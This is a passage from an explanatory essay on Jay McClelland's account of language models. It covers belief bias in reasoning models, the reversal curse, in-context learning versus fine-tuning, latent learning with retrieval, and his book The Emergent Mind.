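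One would expect this sort of blending from the PDP framework, but the finding is about Qwen, not people. Bertolazzi and colleagues note that the two-system theory remains the most influential account of the human bias and that brain studies lend it some support. Qwen's errors also differ from human ones. The people tested in 1983 often accepted invalid arguments with plausible conclusions. When Qwen3-14B answered without intermediate steps, it accepted only 9% of such arguments, but it rejected 39% of valid arguments with implausible conclusions.

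Some critics had argued that models which rely on content are not really reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues replied that people rely on content too, so by this standard people would not be reasoning. That is a good reply, but it does not make the diamond argument valid. The instructions told participants to assume the premises and judge whether the conclusion followed, so anyone who answered "valid" was wrong. Such a model is also likely to be least helpful where people most need help, in checking a bad argument for a believable conclusion.

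### Reasoning models after 2024

The effect is much less stable in models than the 2024 paper might suggest. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured it as the average gain in accuracy when plausibility supports the right answer. For Qwen3-14B, a model trained to write long chains of reasoning, the gain was 21 percentage points when the model answered directly and less than two when it reasoned first. For Qwen2.5-32B, a standard model, reasoning step by step reduced the gain from 35 points to about 10.

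Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and reported a belief bias in 12 of them, with an average of 10.8 points across all 14. Four of the most accurate models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a bias of under two points, but a "thinking" version of Qwen3-Next had a bias of 28. The larger figures are hard to interpret because Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, most of the problems where belief and logic "agreed" were invalid, and most of those where they "conflicted" were valid. By their counts, a program that always answered "invalid" would show a bias of 52 points without having any beliefs, and the Qwen model did call more than half of the valid arguments invalid. The near-zero results are more reliable, because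 those models got almost everything right.

Asking models to reason step by step does not reliably stop them from judging an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote out apparently logical steps and still based their answers on plausibility. *DERELAB* (2026) found a related weakness. In 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, prior beliefs distorted how models revised their conclusions after contrary evidence. In that test too, a thinking mode suppressed the bias in one Qwen model.

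Some reasoning models now differ from people in the opposite direction, by following formal logic more strictly. In classical logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, so "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside." People generally reject this inference. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, found that four openly available reasoning models nearly always accepted inferences of this kind. Instructing the models to use common sense only partly reduced this tendency. The experiment tested forms of inference, not belief bias, but a model that accepts the blue car inference is behaving very much like a logic machine. McClelland's phrase fairly described the models he and his colleagues tested, but it fits the best later reasoning models less well. Training seems to have made much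 of the difference, as his view of schooling would predict.

### The Cambridge talk

In September 2023, while the content-effects study was still in progress, McClelland gave a talk in Cambridge titled *Capturing Intelligence at the Level of Thought* (McClelland, 2023). In the abstract, he granted that neural networks show "apparent creativity and insight" but suggested that they "don't really have thoughts in the same sense that we do".

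He put this tentatively, saying he had "come to feel" it might be a useful way to think. In the abstract, he promises to explain what a thought is and how the systems fall short, but he does neither there, so the abstract alone can't be used to check whether a given model has thoughts. His view is at least consistent with the reasoning study, which compared answers, confidence and response times, because a system could match people on all three and still arrive at its answers differently. In his 2025 book, McClelland said more about what makes a thought coherent.

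### A hundred thousand times more language

By November 2024 McClelland was stressing a different contrast between models and people, in how much experience they need. He told Stanford HAI that the ratio of a model's language data to a person's is 100,000 to one, and rough arithmetic shows that this is reasonable. If we assume a child hears 20,000 words a day, the total over ten years is about 73 million. A hundred thousand times that is about 7 trillion, and developers in 2024 were training large models on trillions of tokens. But the ratio depends heavily on the model. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly 20,000 times the child's total. The comparison also leaves out everything the child sees and does, and the model's text covers far more than any child learns, including law, programming and many languages.

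McClelland attributes part of the problem to backpropagation, which assigns each connection its share of an error. Suppose a model in training predicts that John likes coffee with cream and "sugar", but the text says "honey". The model should learn that John has unusual taste, but it may instead learn to make "sugar" less likely for everyone.

A toy example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the network's leaning towards "honey" is the sum of two weights, one active in every sentence about coffee and the other only when the sentence mentions John. Both start at 0, and the correct total for the sentence about John is 1. Because both connections are active, backpropagation gives them equal shares of the error and raises each weight to 0.5. The network now also leans towards honey for Mary, who takes sugar. Sentences about Mary and other sugar drinkers gradually push the coffee weight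 back to 0, leaving John's weight at 0.5. Another sentence about John and another batch about everyone else will bring his weight to 0.75. A real model has billions of connections to adjust in this way, so it needs many sentences in which the usual preference holds.

McClelland doesn't think the brain learns like this. Several senses contribute at once in the brain, and he wants to find out how it "so efficiently" picks the right connections to change.

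None of this shows that a trained model fails to understand what it has read. The coffee example is about learning through weight changes, but if the sentence about John is in the model's current input, the model can use it immediately through in-context learning. A model that learns slowly can still end up knowing a subject well, so the amount of training it needed is little evidence of how well it represents a situation once trained. Measuring that requires a direct test, such as the one Li, Nye and Andreas ran using text about beakers and chests.

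The gap matters more for what McClelland infers about people from the reasoning study. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their models were trained on far more language than any human encounters, and that the content effects might not emerge with less training data. They propose testing this by training models on a more human-like quantity of text. If the errors appeared only after trillions of words, they would be poor evidence about how children come to make them.

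## 2025 to 2026: memory experiments and The Emergent Mind

A language model can use a fact in its input immediately and flexibly, but if it learns the same fact through changes to its weights, it may be able to use it in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented people. Of these facts, 30 put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

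McClelland, in *Capturing Intelligence in Brains and Machines*, a set of slides for a talk at the US National Academies, showed four figures from this experiment. They are the percentages of questions that the model answered correctly:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

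After training on the sentence about Hawthorne, the model could nearly always say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but when asked about Hawthorne by name, it almost never produced the description. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because answers had to match exactly, and a name is easier to reproduce exactly than a description. Where the model scored zero, it was not close to the right answer, since when the training facts had put the name first, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

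The model can reverse a fact that is in its context, though, and McClelland called this "an exciting clue". He noted that people seem to learn new information using the fast system in and around the hippocampus, rather than in the connections of the neocortex. On this view, a fine-tuned model fails because fine-tuning relies on slow learning alone, while people use both systems. As in 2020, he suggested building the second system into future models.

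The clue has other possible explanations, because the curse also depends on how developers train a model, and they can reduce it without adding anything like a hippocampus. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on a task where Meta's Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training models on text in both directions.

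### The same facts in the weights and in context

McClelland and nine co-authors compared the two kinds of learning more carefully in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025). They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its context. Most of the material used nonsense words, so the model could not have learned the answers beforehand.

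On reversed questions about Berglund's celebrities, the model was nearly perfect when it had the documents in context but scored close to zero after fine-tuning. The test offered four names, so guessing would have given 25%. The fine-tuned model scored below chance because it always chose a name that had appeared at the end of a sentence in training, and the correct name had never appeared in that position.

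Context helped less on the other datasets than it had with the celebrities. One set contained a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to decide whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. The richest set described 110 categories of animals and objects, with real relationships but invented words, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals in this set. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model got these right by using related facts. For example, a model trained on text saying that eagles have wings could use that fact to associate them with birds. When the documents gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else, even context hardly helped.

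They also improved fine-tuning by asking a model to write out what followed from the documents while it had them in context, then adding these inferences to the training data. With this change, fine-tuning roughly matched in-context learning on the celebrities and beat it on several other tests. So weights can store a fact in a reversible form if something works out the reversal first. That weakens the case that a model must have a separate memory when it answers. The experiments covered only one model, which was not one of the newer reasoning models.

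### Plato, Aristotle and the oracle

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), which McClelland again co-authored, treats the reversal curse as one case of a broader weakness. The title refers to experiments on rats that began in the 1920s. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty ignores the food and water it passes in a maze. When it is put back in the maze hungry, it heads for the food, because it learned where the food was even though that was of no use to it at the time.

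Suppose a model's training includes the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", followed by the question "Who did Plato teach?" If the sentence is in its context, the model can answer that question and also "Who taught Aristotle?" Without the sentence, it can still answer the first question, because it has practised it. Lampinen and colleagues predict that it will usually fail the second, although it has learned the fact and knows how to reverse facts in general. The answer is latent in what it learned. (A commercial chatbot gets this one right, since the web states the fact in both directions.)

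They trained small transformers from scratch to control what the models had seen. One experiment used 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an opposite, so that "dax are fiercer than fep" implies "fep are meeker than dax". The training data included all 20,000 forward facts and 19,800 of their reversals, but the model scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals.

A second experiment used 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with others. Some replacements appeared in a codebook's definition but never in a message encoded with that codebook. The model could recite the definition. It could also encode a message with those symbols if the definition was in its context, but not from memory.

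Lampinen and colleagues then gave the models a memory. During training and testing, a program put several earlier documents into the context, at least one of which was relevant to the task. The models now did very well on the missing reversals and the unused code symbols. Agents in simulated mazes also got better at finding objects that had never been their goal, but they remained much worse at finding these than the objects they had practised with.

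The program was an oracle, meaning that it supplied documents already known to be relevant. In one version of the maze, it chose only past trips through the same maze that included the target object and began near the agent's current position. Lampinen and colleagues say that they "deliberately sidestep" the problem of finding the right memory, so their result shows only how much good retrieval could help. When the program supplied irrelevant documents instead, the benefit disappeared.

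Retrieval was also little help unless the models had learned in training to use information in their context. Some documents in the original training data contained a fact together with its reversal, or a definition together with a coded message. Without such documents, success on the key tests was only about 12% for reversals and 6% for codebooks, even with the oracle.

These experiments add a reason for having two learning systems. In 1995, McClelland and his co-authors argued that fast storage in the hippocampus protects older knowledge from interference. *Latent learning* suggests that keeping an experience whole also lets a learner use it later for a purpose nobody foresaw. The evidence from animals is mixed, since damage to the hippocampus impairs latent learning in some experiments but not in others.

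### What the memory of 2026 can do

An ordinary search can replace the oracle in the easiest cases. "Who taught Aristotle?" shares two words with "Plato taught Aristotle", so a search of stored text would probably find the sentence. Finding the right memory is harder when it looks nothing like the current problem.

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, describe how most AI agents now remember. The agent writes notes to an external store, then searches the store and copies what it finds into its context, while its weights stay the same. They compare this to keeping a diary, whose lessons help only when the writer looks them up. They contrast it with expertise in physics, where novices group problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, and experts group them by principles, such as the conservation of energy. More notes do not by themselves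 turn a novice's knowledge into an expert's.

They also work out when a store of examples becomes expensive. Suppose a field has $k$ concepts and each question combines two of them. There are then $k(k-1)/2$ possible pairs. If the store covers a share $s$ of the pairs, and the model gets at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the others right by reasoning from retrieved examples, its overall accuracy is at most

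$$s + (1-s)\alpha.$$

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the target is 90%, $s$ must be at least 0.75, so the system must store more than 3,700 examples. A system that learned the underlying rule in its weights might need far fewer. But if the model can already infer the rule from a few examples well enough for $\alpha$ to reach the target, the argument no longer applies. That may often be true of the strongest models, and Xu and colleagues have not run a matched comparison on one.

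Xu and colleagues want more learning in the weights, while *Latent learning* argues for more retrieval. McClelland's theory of the brain calls for both, along with a way to transfer what is in the fast memory store into slowly learned knowledge. Developers have built a serviceable fast store, but the transfer barely exists, and Xu and colleagues call attempts at it uncommon and experimentally immature. An agent can therefore look up last month's mistakes, but without its notes it does the job no better than before.

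### Thoughts that hang before the mind

McClelland set out his wider view for general readers in *The Emergent Mind*, published in October 2025 and written with Gaurav Suri, a computational neuroscientist at San Francisco State University. They argue that the mind emerges from the interactions of neurons and is not a special kind of entity. In *New book sheds light on intelligence in humans and machines*, an interview about the book published by Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, McClelland says that people are "still smarter than our machines in many ways" and that the machines are in some ways very much like us. Kirkus Reviews (2025) summarises the human advantage as greater flexibility, adaptability and efficiency.

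McClelland was more specific in his podcast interview with the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute. The host counted about eight areas in the book where understanding the brain could improve AI, and McClelland described two. One is learning from less data. He mentioned recent work suggesting that traces of signals last much longer at a neuron's connections than neuroscientists had thought, which may help explain how brains learn so efficiently. The other is two-way processing, which he links to the coherence of thoughts.

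In Cambridge in 2023, he had suggested that neural networks do not have thoughts in the same sense that people do. On the podcast he put it more mildly, saying that human thoughts are "a bit more structured" than those of language models, "but it's only a matter of degree".

He explained the structure with a sentence about making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. For someone who knows about such sandwiches, the parts of the sentence support one another and bring other things to mind, such as the stickiness of the filling. The thought "hangs before the mind", and the listener can repeat the sentence almost word for word. Someone who has never heard Arabic would remember hardly any of the same sentence in Arabic. McClelland added that patients who lose access to the meanings of words also struggle to remember a sequence of them, so meaning seems to stabilise even the sounds.

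He thinks current AI does not fully capture this coherence, and admits that he has not worked out how to build it. Coherence is also hard to test. A language model's ability to repeat a sentence is weak evidence of it, because the model can copy even nonsense that is still in its input. A better test would check whether the model's representations of a scene fit together. Li, Nye and Andreas ran a similar test in 2021, and their classifier rarely recovered a whole scene of beakers correctly from the models' representations. Some of those errors may have been the classifier's, and the models were small by today's standards. We would learn more about McClelland's claim by repeating the test on current models than by collecting more correct answers.

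### Does AI lack feedback?

In KQED's *How Intelligence*, a radio interview with both authors, McClelland described the model of reading that he and Rumelhart built. It has units for letter strokes, letters and whole words, and the connections between the levels run both ways. If a smudged symbol could be an *h* or an *a*, both letter units become partly active. If the symbol stands between *t* and *e*, the unit for *the* also becomes active and sends activation back to *h*. If it stands between *c* and *t*, the unit for *cat* sends activation back to *a* instead.

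McClelland complained on the podcast that today's AI has nothing like this. He said an image passes forward through many layers with "no reciprocal interaction backward through the network", so one part of the image cannot affect how the network interprets another. That last point is too strong, because in image models that use attention, each part of the image can influence the others at every layer.

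He is right that information does not flow back down. In a language model with 40 layers, the fifth layer processes each word using the fourth layer's output for that word and the words before it. It never receives the fortieth layer's output for any of them. If the upper layers identify the smudge as an *h*, that result cannot correct the lower layers during that pass.

A language model's later layers can influence its earlier layers on the next pass, because each token the model produces returns to the first layer as input. A reasoning model may repeat this thousands of times before it answers. This is real feedback, but it conveys limited information. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas in the reading model every active word can send graded signals to all its letters at once.

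It is less clear whether this difference in design limits what the models can do. A stack of layers can imitate several rounds of feedback by using different layers for each round, which is roughly how McClelland and his co-authors had described BERT in 2020. McClelland did not name a task that a network would fail because it lacks backward connections, and he acknowledged that neuroscientists disagree about what these connections do in the brain.

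### Meaning, goals and consciousness

In *Baby steps*, a review in the *Morning Star*, Ruth Aylett recommends the book but raises the more basic objection that neural networks have no idea what anything means. Her example is a small network from the book that sorts gang members into the Jets and the Sharks by their personal characteristics. People know that the inputs describe a person and the output names a gang, but the network only turns some numbers into others. Aylett thinks the same is true of language models, and that this is why they so often produce plausible falsehoods.

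McClelland defines understanding as representing the objects in a situation and how they relate. By that definition, the gang network understands very little, but a language model that keeps track of which chest is empty, and uses that information in what it writes, has some understanding. A plausible falsehood is then evidence of poor or partial understanding, which people have too. Aylett would probably reject the definition. She suggests that meaning comes from being in the world, physically and socially, and no classifier trained on a model's vectors could show that. McClelland also regarded the lack of grounding as a serious limitation in 2020, so they disagree mainly about whether a system without grounding understands a little or not at all.

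According to Aylett, the last chapters discuss three supposed limits of artificial networks: that they cannot reason logically, cannot have motivations or follow goals, and cannot be conscious. She presents these as limitations of Suri and McClelland's approach, but the two can hardly accept the last two as limits on neural networks in general, because they think the brain is a neural network. On KQED, Suri said that a person goes to the fridge because neurons that detect thirst activate others that start the movement. McClelland said that conscious experience arises from integrated activity across many areas of the brain. Neither of them said that any existing AI system has desires or experiences. On logic, McClelland told the podcast that any rules in language are latent in the sequences of words, and that a network picks them up in its connections. This describes how networks might come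 to follow rules, so he does not seem to accept the first limit either.

McClelland does not appear to have commented publicly in 2026 on reasoning models or on the mathematics that AI has produced. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell interviewed him in *Machine Learning meets Cognitive Neuroscience with Jay McClelland* (2026), part of the series *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?* Its published description mentions only his fifty years of modelling the mind and his part in the neural network research of the 1980s. The interview came out on April 27, almost seven months before Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.
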